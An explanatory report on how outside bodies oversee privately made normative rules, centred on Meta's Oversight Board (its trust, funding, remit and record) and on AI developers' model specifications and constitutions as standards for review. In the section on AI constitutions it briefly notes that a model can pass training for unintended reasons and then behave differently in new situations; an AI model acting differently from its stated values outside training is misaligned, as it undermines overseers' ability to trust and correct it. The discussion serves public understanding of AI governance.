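# Public oversight of privately made rules: what media, bioethics and research review bodies suggest for AI values

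## What are privately made normative rules, and who can oversee them?

A normative rule is a rule about what ought to be allowed, refused, favoured or treated as fair. Engineers can settle a technical specification, such as a video file format, by testing what works, but people who fully understand a normative rule can still disagree about whether it is right. Parliaments make normative rules, and so do private companies, usually for their own products.

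An oversight body is an organisation outside a company's line of management that reviews, approves, sanctions or advises on the company's rules or decisions. Press councils hear complaints against newspapers, Ofcom regulates British broadcasters, and research ethics boards decide whether scientists may begin a study on human subjects. Meta's Oversight Board, which is much newer, rules on what Facebook and Instagram remove. AI developers now write normative rules for their models too, and some lawyers and AI researchers have begun to ask who should check those rules.

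### Three rules that private companies made

Under Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy, users of Facebook, Instagram and Threads may not attack people on the basis of "protected characteristics", which include race, religious affiliation, caste, sex and gender identity. Both the list and the policy's exceptions reflect moral choices. Age is protected only in combination with another characteristic, migrants are protected from the most severe attacks but not from milder ones, and political belief is not on the list. Meta forbids users to call people mentally ill on the basis of race but allows the same allegation on the basis of gender or sexual orientation, citing "political and religious discourse about transgenderism and homosexuality". An earlier version, which Meta keeps in its change log, did not have this exception and included a ban, since dropped, on describing women as household objects.

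Meta rewrote the policy in January 2025 and presented the new rules as less politicised. Kate Klonick, a law professor who studies content moderation, told The Intercept (2025) that drawing such lines "was always a political enterprise" and that the new rules were no more neutral than the old ones.

A news channel makes a normative rule when it decides who may present political programmes. GB News, a British channel, gave Jacob Rees-Mogg a programme in 2023, when he was a sitting Conservative MP. A channel with a different view of fairness would not let serving politicians present, arguing that viewers cannot expect a party member to question allies and rivals equally hard. GB News could answer that viewers at least know where such a presenter stands, and no measurement would settle the dispute.

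OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, publishes a rulebook for its models called the Model Spec, which it last rewrote in October 2026. OpenAI wants the models to approach questions objectively by default. But they can take a side when someone asks them to (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). The request must be explicit, and the model should not guess at it from what the person seems to want to hear (Newsroom America, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*).

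Many people will think this policy is right, but someone still has to decide which questions are contested and which views belong in an objective answer. A model that gives several sides on abortion but only one on whether vaccines cause autism reflects a judgement about where reasonable disagreement ends. That judgement is an AI value choice, meaning a developer's decision about how a model should treat contested moral, political or social matters, whether written down or produced by training.

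OpenAI accepts that it makes such choices. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company wrote that in ethics, "Intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make." For example, when a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, OpenAI wants the model to supply it. The company counts an answer that starts with ethical questions about the trade as a violation, though many doctors would prefer such an answer.

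OpenAI has a defence against the charge that it imposes its morals. It wants its models to follow instructions, within limits, because if they followed only the instructions OpenAI thought good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This only partly answers the charge, because defaults still govern everyone who does not think to change them, and no user can change the hard limits. Putting a customer's instructions ahead of the model's view of the social good is also a moral position, even if it is a defensible one.

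### Why the people affected have no vote

The people who live with these rules did not elect the people who wrote them, though companies do seek input. At OpenAI, any employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a broad group of staff across departments approves the final text. The company also collects public comments and reports making many changes in response, but it chooses which comments to act on. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is less explicit about procedure. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that the company's published "constitution" for Claude leaves open who must approve changes to it.

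The companies also consider their own interests when they write these rules. In its March 2026 account of the Model Spec, OpenAI listed three goals behind the document, one of which was to maintain the company's "license to operate". That goal is understandable, since a firm that regulators shut down can't serve anybody, but it means the same people weigh the public's interest against their employer's.

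Customers can exercise some oversight by leaving, a check that critics tend to underrate. Joe Carlsmith, who helped write Claude's constitution but was speaking for himself, argued in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* (2026) that published constitutions help people decide which AI to use, especially where companies take a wide variety of approaches. Anthropic found some variety in a study it published in 2025, which tested models from several companies on scenarios in which two values conflict. Claude models gave more weight than the others to "ethical responsibility", OpenAI's models tended to favour efficiency, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok more often stressed emotional connection.

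Still, being able to choose among companies' rules gives customers little power to shape any of them, and it gives third parties none. Facebook users can insult a woman who has no account, and a job applicant does not choose the model an employer uses to sort applications.

A vote may not be the right remedy anyway. Few people want readers to vote on a newspaper's editorial line, and a free press depends on their not doing so. These rules lack legitimacy, which gives people subject to a rule or authority good reason to accept it beyond the power behind it. Legitimacy can come from elections, but also from published reasons and a fair hearing before someone with no stake in the outcome. An oversight body can provide the reasons and the hearing where an election is impossible or unwise.

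### Independence, reach and track record

Whether a body supplies them depends first on its independence, both formal and practical. Formal independence is what statutes, charters and contracts provide on appointments, terms of office, removal, budget and powers. Yoshino and Lemos (2026) set a demanding standard for it in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*. They argue that a body must be able to bind the company and must control its own membership, and that the company must be unable to claw back funding or penalise members for unwelcome decisions. They also want fixed, staggered terms, with removal only for cause. Both sit on the Oversight Board and so have an interest in the model they recommend, but anyone can check a charter for these provisions.

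De facto independence is harder to check. It is the extent to which a body makes decisions in practice without pressure from those it oversees or from government. A member with a secure term may still go easy on the company that pays her or on a minister who could offer her the next job, while an adviser with no legal protection may speak bluntly because his reputation rests on work elsewhere. When the pressure succeeds, the body is captured, meaning that its decisions shift towards the interests of those it oversees or of the government of the day.

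Even a fully independent body may have little reach, meaning that it can examine only a small share of the relevant companies, products and decisions. A press council, for example, has no reach over a newspaper that never joined. Reach can also be incomplete within a single company. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* applies to its mainline, general-access models, and Anthropic acknowledges that some models it built for specialised uses do not fully fit the document. A reviewer limited to examining Claude's behaviour under the constitution might never see those models.

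A body's track record is what it has decided, what was then done, and what changed as a result. The overseen party must carry out a binding decision, either by law or by its own prior commitment. It may decline a recommendation, though it may have to answer publicly. Researchers and the bodies themselves often report an implementation rate, the share of recommendations counted as carried out. This rate depends on who does the counting. The Oversight Board's own tally, which Yoshino and Lemos cite, includes recommendations that Meta adopted only in part, so a stricter count would be lower. A body can also raise its rate by recommending only what the company already planned to do, so the rate means little without knowing what the body recommended.

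### Sources of authority and kinds of work

Oversight bodies draw their authority from four sources, and each source sets a different limit on reach.

- Statute or licence. The law creates the powers, and the overseen party cannot decline them. This is statutory regulation. A broadcaster that needs a licence to stay on air has a strong reason to obey the authority that can revoke it. The weak point is the state itself, which writes the statute and often appoints the people who run the regulator.
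- A company's own binding commitment. A company can sign a contract or charter under which it must carry out another body's rulings. Most arrangements of this type are self-regulation, meaning oversight that an industry sets up, pays for and joins by choice. Companies that expect to lose can stay out.
- A condition of funding. A university that takes public research money accepts review of the research as part of the bargain. Private laboratories that take no such money may escape.
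- Advice alone. The body has only its arguments and its standing, and it can address anyone because it can compel no one.

These bodies also do different kinds of work. Some judge cases after the event, usually after a complaint. This lets them deal with real facts, but they see only the cases that reach them. Others write or approve codes, which gives them control over the normative rule itself. Others conduct prior review, which means examining an activity before it may begin. This catches harm before it happens but delays everyone, including the many applicants whose plans are harmless. Others publish advisory reports that companies, legislators and courts may use or ignore.

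The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee reviewed genetic engineering for the National Institutes of Health, the main US government funder of medical research. US research ethics boards apply the ethical principles for research on people set out in the Belmont Report of 1979.

| Body | Main source of authority | Judges cases afterwards | Writes or approves codes | Reviews beforehand | Advises in public |
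|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Oversight Board | Company's binding commitment | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Ofcom (British broadcasting) | Statute and licence | Yes | Yes | No | Some |
| Press councils | Mostly publishers' own commitment | Yes | Often | No | Some |
| National bioethics commissions | Advice alone | No | No | No | Yes |
| Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee | Condition of funding | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
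| Research ethics boards | Condition of funding, with statute for some research | No | No | Yes | No |

Some of these entries are simplified. A law may create a bioethics commission but only let it give advice. Meta must obey the Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts but may decline its policy recommendations. This seriously limits the Board's oversight of privately made rules, because if it overturns the removal of a post, Meta has to restore the post but can keep the rule behind the removal.

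### AI constitutions and model specifications

An outside body also needs a standard to judge a company against. For AI models, the obvious candidate is the document that Anthropic calls a constitution and OpenAI calls a model specification. Carlsmith, who thinks the name is unimportant, defines it minimally as a description of the values and behaviour its writers intend for an AI system. Anthropic treats its constitution as "the final authority on our vision for Claude" and wrote it primarily for Claude to read. OpenAI wrote the Model Spec mainly for people, so that staff, users and policymakers can debate what the models should do.

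The contents differ too. OpenAI ranks instructions in a "chain of command". Nobody outside the company can override the hard rules at the top, such as the refusal to help build a bomb. Users can change the defaults below them. They can shift the weaker defaults, such as tone, implicitly, but must ask explicitly to shift the stronger ones, which include objectivity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, contrasts these rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Claude's constitution, and thinks the October 2026 rewrite increased the difference. An outsider can probably test whether a model obeys a rule more easily than whether it has a virtue.

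Both documents shape a model's behaviour through training, and the model does not look them up like a statute when a hard case arrives. A developer can also give the text to a model as instructions, but Carlsmith considers its role in creating and grading training data more important. In outline, people or other models write examples of the intended behaviour, or score candidate answers by how well they fit the document, and training then makes the high-scoring kind of answer more likely. When OpenAI announced the first Model Spec in 2024, it planned to use the text as guidelines for staff who work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people's ratings of a model's answers steer its training. Developers can also test a trained model against the document. In March 2026 OpenAI released a set of scenarios that checks its models against as many of the Spec's statements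 as a small number of examples can cover.

Both companies admit that their models do not fully follow the text. OpenAI explains that training can lag behind a new version, can accidentally teach behaviour that contradicts the text, and can never cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

These documents therefore have two weaknesses as a standard for oversight. First, the company can change them for its day-to-day convenience, and Yoshino and Lemos would accept company-written standards, including constitutions, only if it could not. Second, people who object to a change have no body to appeal to that could make the company reconsider. In October 2026, OpenAI removed a section headed "Love humanity" as part of what it described as retiring style guidance. Mowshowitz objected that loving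 humanity is not a matter of style, but he could only publish his objection.

The other weakness is that the text records only what a company intends. Training can produce an AI value choice by accident, and that choice may not appear in any document. To find it, a reviewer has to test the models and may also need to see the training data and grading instructions.

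## How is Meta's Oversight Board built to be independent?

In November 2018, Mark Zuckerberg proposed an outside body to hear appeals against content decisions by Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021). Facebook published the Board's charter in September 2019 alongside *Establishing Structure and Governance for an Independent Oversight Board* (2019), an announcement that also promised bylaws and a code of conduct. In October 2019, the company created a trust to hold the Board's money. *Preparing the Way Forward for Facebook's Oversight Board* (Harris, 2020) proposed the first bylaws in January 2020. Facebook named the first members that May, and they began accepting cases in October.

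Facebook had to pay for the Board without being able to punish it. An employee who rules against her employer can lose her job, so Facebook put a trust and another company between itself and the Board's members.

### The trust and the company it owns

Meta funds the trust, whose current agreement is public (Oversight Board, 2026). The trust owns Oversight Board LLC, a company that signs the members' contracts, employs the staff and pays the bills. The current charter (Oversight Board, 2023) lists the Board's powers, and the current bylaws (Oversight Board, 2025) set out its procedures. If the documents conflict, the trust agreement takes precedence, followed by the company's agreement, the charter and the bylaws.

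Meta's central promise, made in the charter, is that the board's rulings on cases are binding and that Meta will carry them out promptly unless doing so could break the law. But in the trust agreement, which ranks above the charter, Meta states only that it intends to follow them.

The Board's trust is a Delaware purpose trust, which serves an aim. Most private trusts instead hold property for particular people, who can go to court if the trustees misuse it. The founder of a purpose trust can divide duties among the trustees and change what the law would otherwise require of them, according to Business Law Today (2019). Meta used this freedom to keep some control by requiring the trustees to get its consent before they amend the agreement, form another company or move money to another trust.

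The individual trustees also manage the LLC. Under the 2023 version of its agreement (Oversight Board, 2023), they oversee the Board's operations but may not interfere with which cases it takes or how it decides them. By June 2025 the Board's co-chairs had joined them as managers, with a say over the budget and the choice of executive director.

### Who appoints and removes members and trustees

| | At the start | Now |
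|---|---|---|
| Choosing members | Meta picked the co-chairs, then chose the other members jointly with them | A committee of members proposes, the Board votes, and the trustees appoint |
| Removing members | Trustees, only for breaking the code of conduct | The same |
| Appointing trustees | Meta | Meta |
| Number of individual trustees | 3 to 11 | 3 to 6 |
| Trustees' terms | Five years | Two years, then three-year terms |
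| When Meta can make a trustee resign without cause | Six months around the end of a term | The last six months of any term and the first months of a renewed one |

Members can serve up to three terms of three years each, and the trustees may not remove a member because of a decision on content. The managers of the LLC need the trustees' consent to remove anyone, but the individual managers and the individual trustees are the same people, so this requirement adds little as a second check.

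The trustees have much less protection. Meta can force a trustee out without a reason during a window at the start of each renewed term. The trust agreement gives the window's length as "sixtwelve (612) months", apparently because six was changed to twelve without the old figure being deleted. If twelve is correct, the window covers half of every renewed term. Under Facebook's *Oversight Board Trust* (2019), the usual window was six months in every five years. Meta can also remove a trustee at any time if someone has filed a formal complaint with law enforcement alleging gross negligence or certain crimes, even if no court has ruled on it.

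Because the members choose their own colleagues and can be removed only for cause, they come close to the standard that Yoshino and Lemos set, but the trustees who appoint them do not. Meta could use its power over the trustees to influence the membership, but only slowly, because trustees can reject the Board's candidates but can't propose their own.

The trustees' careers may protect their independence better than their contracts do. The Oversight Board's *How We Are Governed* lists trustees such as Kate O'Regan, a former judge of South Africa's Constitutional Court, and Robert Post, a former dean of Yale Law School. Such trustees have reputations to lose if they give way to Meta, although each trustee also receives at least $200,000 a year from the trust.

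### From appeal to ruling: the councillor video

In November 2025 a Facebook user posted a short video that appeared to show a Labour councillor in Scotland saying that refugees were welcome "even if they rape our women". She had never said this. The video was apparently AI-generated, and the sound did not quite match her face. Two people, including the councillor, reported it as bullying and harassment. Meta left it up, and no human reviewed it even after both appealed.

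Under the Oversight Board's bylaws, a person who posted or reported an item has 15 days after Meta's final decision to appeal to the Board. Meta can also refer cases that it considers significant and difficult, and the Board is free to reject them.

A committee of Board members selects cases by majority vote, normally within 90 days, and the full Board can override its choices. When the Board raised the video with Meta, the company concluded that the video broke no rule and needed no AI label. If Meta had admitted a mistake, the Board could have settled the case with a summary decision. Summary decisions also bind Meta, as do the expedited decisions the Board makes within 30 days in urgent cases.

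In a standard case, staff assign five members to a panel, at random where possible, with at least one from the region that the content mainly affects. The Board does not publish the panel members' names. The panel reads a statement from the person who appealed and Meta's reasons for its decision, and it can consult experts and take public comments. It can ask Meta for more information, but Meta may refuse if it considers the request unnecessary, technically unworkable or legally risky. This is a weakness, because Meta holds much of the evidence about its own conduct.

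The panel deliberates in private, and no member may abstain. The whole Board then reviews the panel's draft ruling, and a majority can send the case to a new panel. Meta may check a ruling for private information before it is published but may not change its substance. The Board aims to finish within 90 days of announcing that it has taken a case.

The ruling on the video came on 17 September 2026, ten months after the post. As the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026) explains, members considered three of Meta's policies:

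- **Hateful Conduct.** Most members found a violation, because the video accused refugees as a group of serious sexual crimes. Meta had argued that it concerned only some refugees. A minority thought that the video was aimed at the councillor's supposed views, and that political speech deserves a higher threshold for removal.
- **Misinformation.** Most members would not have removed the video on this ground, but would have added a "High Risk AI" label. One minority preferred a milder label. Another would have removed the video, partly because Meta applies few AI labels in practice.
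- **Bullying and Harassment.** The Board found no ground for removal, because this policy protects public figures less than private individuals.

The councillor got the result she wanted, but only because the video attacked refugees. Under the majority's reasoning, Meta could have labeled an equally false video of her and left it up if it hadn't attacked a protected group.

Meta had seven days to remove the video. It also had to look for identical posts in a similar context and remove them if it had the technical and operational capacity. The majority also wanted high-risk labels in more situations, measures to reduce the spread of deceptive AI content, heavier penalties for accounts that repeatedly share it, and more data on when Meta applies labels. Constantin (2026), in *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*, counted nine recommendations across this case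 and another about a video mocking a young Muslim campaigner. Meta had 60 days to answer them publicly but could decline them all.

### Why a company faces a test written for states

Under the charter, the Board checks Meta's decisions against Meta's own policies and values. It must also pay "particular attention" to the effect of removing content, in light of human rights norms that protect free expression. The Board has developed its main legal method from this short clause. It applies a three-part test from Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, and a restriction on speech must pass all three parts.

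1. Legality: the rule must be public and clear enough for people to know what it forbids.
2. Legitimate aim: the restriction must serve a purpose that the treaty recognises, such as protecting public order or the rights of others.
3. Necessity and proportionality: the restriction must be needed for that purpose, and no milder measure would achieve it.

In a comment to the Board about disabled accounts, the digital rights group SMEX (2026) used the third part to argue that Meta should permanently disable an account only as a last resort, after trying milder measures such as suspending some of its features. The members who disagreed about labels for the councillor video were also arguing about proportionality, since a label restricts speech less than removal does.

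The treaty binds governments, and Meta is not a party to it. The usual link to companies is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which they have a responsibility to respect human rights even where no law requires it. Meta accepted this responsibility in a 2021 policy.

The Board has good reason to borrow the test. If it used only Meta's policies, it could find that Meta had broken a rule but would have no basis for calling the rule itself unjust. National law would not help much either, because Meta has users in nearly every country and those countries' laws conflict.

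But a test strict enough for governments may be too strict for Meta, which can only remove a speaker from its platforms, not imprison her. Publishers are also normally free to decide what they carry, so a newspaper needn't prove that rejecting a letter was necessary and proportionate. This objection is weaker for a platform with billions of users, where a politician or campaigner who is removed can lose much of her audience.

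The test also leaves much to judgement. In the councillor's case, members applying the same standards reached three different answers on misinformation. But the test does give the Board a set of questions that Meta did not write. If one of Meta's rules fails the test, however, the Board can only recommend a change.

### What the Board cannot review

The Board has only the powers the charter lists. It can request information, interpret Meta's policies, order Meta to allow or remove content, and uphold or reverse designations, such as one that puts a warning screen over a violent image. It must explain its decisions and can advise Meta on policy, either as part of a case or when Meta asks.

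The list does not include ranking, the process Meta's software uses to order the posts people see, and the current bylaws do not add it. The Board can order Meta to delete a video but not to stop promoting one. In the councillor's case, it could only advise Meta to reduce the spread of deceptive AI content. Product design is also missing from both documents, so the Board has no power over how a feed or a sharing button works.

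The Board's remit over advertising is less clear. Under the bylaws, users will be able to appeal decisions about advertisements, groups, pages, profiles and events "in the future", with no date given. Meta can already refer types of content that users cannot appeal, so it can send the Board an advertisement. The remit can also grow in practice. For example, by June 2026 the Board was receiving comments on disabled accounts.

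The bylaws also explicitly bar the Board from reviewing content on WhatsApp, Messenger or Instagram Direct, or posts in Facebook's marketplace, fundraisers and dating service. The Board cannot review decisions about intellectual property, or cases in which a ruling could expose Meta to criminal liability or government action.

Meta cannot shrink this remit on its own. It needs consent from the LLC's individual managers to amend the articles on its own duties and on users' appeals, and from two-thirds of the Board to remove a power from the article on its duties. But nobody can extend the remit without Meta's agreement, so Meta controls whether outsiders ever review its ranking systems.

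### What the trust protects when it needs refilling

According to Paul and Wang's *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025), Facebook committed $130 million when it launched the Board in 2019, and Meta added $150 million in 2022. In 2024 Meta pledged funding for three more years. Paul and Wang report at least $35 million a year, while Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026) reports at least $30 million. Both articles cite a blog post by the Board.

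Meta cut the Board's funding significantly in 2026, signalled further cuts for 2027 and 2028, and told members that it might stop paying after that, according to sources in Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board*. Staff expected another round of layoffs. In May 2026 the co-chair Paolo Carozza announced additional funding from Meta to secure operations through 2028, but the Board did not disclose the amount (*Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*).

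The trust is irrevocable, so Meta cannot take back what it has paid in, even if it dislikes the Board's rulings. Meta may exchange the trust's assets for others only if the trustees agree that the value is equal. If the trustees decide that the trust can no longer fulfil its purpose, they and Meta jointly choose organisations that protect free expression to receive the remaining money. When the Board criticised Meta's policy overhaul in April 2025, a Meta spokesperson told Paul and Wang that the funding commitment had not changed.

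The trust protects the Board only until its money runs out. Under the trust agreement, the trustees may recommend that Meta pay more, and Meta may refuse "in its sole and absolute discretion". Under the bylaws, Meta bases future funding on the trust's reports about how effectively the Board operates, so the company also assesses the body that reviews it. An endowment would solve this problem, but at a return of 4% a year, the trust would need $750 million to spend $30 million annually without touching its capital. Meta's first two commitments totaled $280 million.

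Platformer linked the cuts to shifting priorities and to Meta's search for savings to pay for AI infrastructure, so they do not prove retaliation. The members were still criticizing Meta in September 2026, when they called its deepfake rules "consistently and fundamentally inadequate". But a body negotiating over its survival has a reason to avoid quarrels with its only funder, and layoffs reduce the work it can do, whatever their motive.

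Meta can also withhold work from the Board. Platformer's sources said that Meta's referrals of cases and policy questions had slowed. Users can still appeal, so the Board will not run out of posts to judge, but it can issue a policy opinion outside a case only if Meta requests one.

One option in the negotiations is a break with Meta, after which the trust would create a new body to do similar work for other technology companies. The trust's purpose now extends to "one or more online platforms", which could allow such a plan. But the trustees would need Meta's consent to form a new company to carry it out.

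## What has the Oversight Board changed at Meta?

The Board has changed Meta mostly through non-binding recommendations. Its rulings on individual posts bind the company but are too few to affect most users, while a single recommendation can change how Meta treats millions of people. Meta has accepted many recommendations for clearer rules, better notices and faster reviews. It has resisted questions about its political role, and in January 2025 it rewrote some of its most contested rules without warning the Board.

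### Few rulings, many recommendations

The Board received 558,235 appeals in 2024, a third more than the year before, according to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* (2025). It issued 65 decisions that year, about one for every 8,600 appeals. Thirty-one of the 65 were summary decisions, in which Meta reversed its position on the post after the Board selected the case. According to Yoshino and Lemos, the Board had issued more than 200 decisions in total by July 2026.

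Other bodies handle far more disputes than the Oversight Board. EU law lets users take a platform's decision to a certified outside body. One of these, Appeals Centre Europe, received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). It disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases where it could review the content, but platforms don't have to follow its decisions. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that, by the end of August 2025, Meta had carried out only about half of the centre's decisions against it that it had answered.

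Meta has honoured all the Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts, according to the Board's five-year report, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* (December 2025). But in *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* (2024), the Stanford law professor Evelyn Douek found that neither Meta nor the Board publicly tracked how widely Meta applied rulings to identical posts.

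According to Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Louise Turner, 2026), the company had responded to 326 recommendations by 31 December 2025, though some of the responses were refusals. Yoshino and Lemos cite the Board's count that Meta has adopted roughly 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. The Board's annual report for 2024 gave a similar figure, 74% of 317, which included recommendations still in progress and those that Meta described as work it already did. In its five-year report, the Board simply calls the 75% "implemented".

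Much of the work was unfinished at the end of 2025. In an appendix on its progress, Meta marked 21 of 89 recommendations as complete, 49 as in progress and 17 as long term, and planned no further updates on the other two.

The recommendations also differ greatly in importance. In 2021 the Board advised Meta to translate its rules into Punjabi, one of the world's most widely spoken languages. In another case that year, it found that Meta had lost track of an internal policy exception for three years. Douek argues that such changes show Meta's negligence more than the Board's vigilance, though she thinks the Board did speed up the translation.

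### Donald Trump's suspension

After supporters of Donald Trump stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Facebook suspended the president's accounts indefinitely. It then asked the Board whether the suspension should stand. In May 2021 the Board agreed with the suspension but objected to its having no end date, and gave Facebook six months to decide again. Facebook settled on two years and restored the accounts in early 2023.

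Douek thinks the Board avoided the question it existed to answer. It looked tough by criticising Facebook's procedure, but did not test whether the company would obey an unwelcome ruling on Trump himself. The Board had the power to decide Trump's case, and Facebook had asked it to, although a defender could reply that appeal courts often send a case back when the first decision-maker has invented a penalty.

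The Board also recommended a policy on crises, and in August 2022 Meta created a protocol that gives its staff extra tools when a situation meets criteria set in advance. The Board still considers the protocol too slow to start, and has asked for changes after cases about riots in Britain and the conflict in Syria.

The other recommendation was that Facebook review its potential role in the false story of election fraud that led to the violence, and publish its findings. According to Douek, Meta refused to do this in any meaningful way. It had an understandable reason to refuse, since such a review could have produced evidence for lawsuits and legislators. This recommendation also dealt most directly with Facebook's responsibility for what had happened.

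### Cross-check, the separate track for prominent accounts

Meta gives some accounts extra protection from mistaken removals through a programme called cross-check. When a post by a user on a cross-check list appeared to break a rule, it stayed up while more reviewers looked at it, whereas Meta could remove an ordinary user's post straight away. The extra review often took days, and backlogs could stretch it to weeks or months. A threat or an intimate image posted without consent could reach most of its audience in that time.

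The public learned about the programme from a whistleblower in 2021. Meta then asked the Board for a policy opinion, and the Board published one in December 2022 with 32 recommendations. The Board wanted clear criteria for joining the lists, more openness about how the programme worked, a right of appeal and much faster reviews. In its answers to the Board, Meta admitted that "a lack of governance" had allowed some users to escape enforcement.

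Meta changed how it draws up, audits and monitors the lists, and it worked through the backlog. It told the Board that for 90% of the tasks created in the first half of 2023, reviews and any resulting enforcement took 96% less time than in the previous six months. The figure is Meta's own and excludes the other 10% of tasks, which may include the slowest. Even so, a fall this large suggests a real improvement.

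Cross-check is probably the best evidence that the Board is useful. Outsiders could complain about the programme, but only the Board could question Meta about it. The Board obtained details that the company had kept private and published many of them. But Meta kept the separate track and still decides who belongs on it.

### The January 2025 overhaul

In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg ended Meta's US fact-checking programme, in which outside organisations checked posts for false claims. He replaced it with Community Notes, which lets users add corrections and context to each other's posts. Meta loosened its hate speech rules at the same time, including the rule on allegations of mental illness based on gender or sexual orientation.

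The announcement took the Board by surprise, according to Platformer's *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong*. The Board had spent four years advising Meta on these policies, but the company did not need its permission to change them. In its first statement, the Board welcomed the news that Meta would revise its approach to fact-checking, a response Platformer called "bizarrely upbeat".

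Some critics thought the Board should close. Ben Wyskida spoke for the Real Facebook Oversight Board, a group of critics with no connection to the official Board. He said the official Board's members should resign en masse because Meta had "sidelined, ignored, and marginalized" them (Fast Company's *What does Meta’s Oversight Board even do?* (2025)).

The Board became more critical in April 2025. It said that Meta had replaced the fact-checkers "hastily" and recommended that the company study how well the new system worked, according to Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* (2025). A divided Board also upheld Meta's decisions to leave up anti-trans posts in two closely watched cases.

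Those two rulings could reflect the preference for free expression that the Board's members have had from the start, rather than fear of Meta. By July 2023, they had concluded in only eight cases that a post should come down. Still, Meta kept both Community Notes and the exception on mental illness, and the Board had no power to make it withdraw them.

### Community Notes, account bans and elections in 2026

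Later in 2025, Meta asked the Board which factors to consider when expanding Community Notes beyond the United States, and how to weigh them. This was a narrower question than whether users' notes can adequately replace professional fact-checkers. In March 2026 the Board warned that a global rollout carried human rights risks. The warning did not stop the expansion, and by October Meta was testing the notes in 16 Latin American countries.

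The Board also reviewed a permanent account ban for the first time, in a case involving threats against a journalist. In June 2026, it criticised Meta for reviewing two credible threats too slowly, which left the journalist at risk. It also criticised Meta for having no clear framework for deciding when a safety concern justifies permanently disabling an account, and suggested that a long suspension might sometimes be enough. Bell (2026), in *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*, reported that the Board had "due process concerns" about how Meta handles bans.

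Many users had wanted this review for years, because losing an account can harm them far more than losing a post. But Meta did not have to follow the Board's suggestions about future bans.

In October 2026 the board's co-chairs criticised Meta's conduct during elections in the United States and Brazil. Shortly before the US midterms, Meta had removed the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest movement opposed to Trump. In Brazil it had restricted the advertising accounts of President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who was running for re-election, under its fraud policies. Meta blamed technical glitches for the removals, while critics alleged suppression, according to *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (Combs, 2026).

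The Oversight Board (2026) treated both as enforcement errors that Meta's safeguards should have caught. It asked why No Kings had not been covered by cross-check, which Meta can use to ensure that a person reviews an important civic account before any removal. Four years after the Board's opinion, Meta had made cross-check faster, but a protest movement could still lose its account during a campaign because nobody had put it on the list.

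The co-chairs also returned to a recommendation the Board had made after Brazil's 2022 election, that Meta build a framework for judging its election work and publish the results. In June 2025 Meta confirmed that it had done so, with a framework of eight "pillars". In its five-year report, the Board called this a positive step but said it had not yet seen the framework in use. By October 2026 Meta was still publishing figures on its activity, such as how many accounts it had removed, but no measures of how well its enforcement worked. Meta could therefore report the recommendation as implemented without giving outsiders the information they needed to judge its performance.

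Unusually, the Board did not attach this statement to a case. In December 2025 co-chair Paolo Carozza told Platformer that comparisons with a court had made the Board too hesitant to speak about Meta's wider conduct. Platformer had complained of the Board's silence on several scandals that year, including evidence that Meta's rules allowed chatbots to engage in "sensual" roleplay with children. The Board can raise such matters more quickly in a statement than in a ruling, but Meta has no duty to respond to a statement.

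### A measured effect: notices about government requests

Governments often ask platforms to remove posts, and users may never learn that an official was involved. The Board addressed this problem in a 2021 case in which Meta had wrongly removed a post about the solitary confinement of Abdullah Öcalan, the founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party. The Board recommended that Meta tell users when it removes their posts at a government's request.

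Meta agreed, and it now also names the government body unless the law forbids it. Turner reported that after Meta improved its notices about formal government reports of illegal content, notification rates rose over one year by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram. Rates for content that Meta restricts under local law were approaching 100%.

Douek acknowledges that campaigners had raised concerns about secret government requests for years without achieving this much, so the Board very likely made a difference. Users who know that the police wanted a post removed can challenge the request or tell a journalist. But the notice does not restore the post, and Turner's figures do not show whether governments now make fewer improper requests.

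Douek objects more broadly to such measurements because the Board has usually tracked whether Meta changed a procedure, rather than whether the change improved people's lives. For example, the Board reported that a new system had sent an extra 1,000 posts about breast cancer to human reviewers in 28 days. That is an improvement only if the reviewers made better decisions than the software, and the number doesn't show whether they did.

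The Board has since tried to measure effects on speech. After it persuaded Meta to stop automatically removing posts that used the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", about people whom Meta considers dangerous, the Board's data team compared widely viewed posts from before and after the change. It found 19.5% more posts a day containing the word. This is better evidence than a count of accepted recommendations, and it did not depend on Meta's assessment of itself. However, the later period began in October 2024, when wars in Gaza and Lebanon gave people many reasons to write about martyrs, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of the wars from that of the new rule.

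### Does the Board restrain Meta or legitimise it?

Douek offers the most developed argument that the Board serves Meta's interests even when it criticises the company. The Board has no legal power, she argues, and Meta obeys it because doing so earns the company a reputation for accepting oversight. Meta could stop if the disadvantages of obeying came to outweigh that benefit. The Board therefore needs to look tough enough for the public to respect it, without demanding so much that Meta stops cooperating. One member described the dilemma in 2023: "if we play too hardball, they may shut us out entirely".

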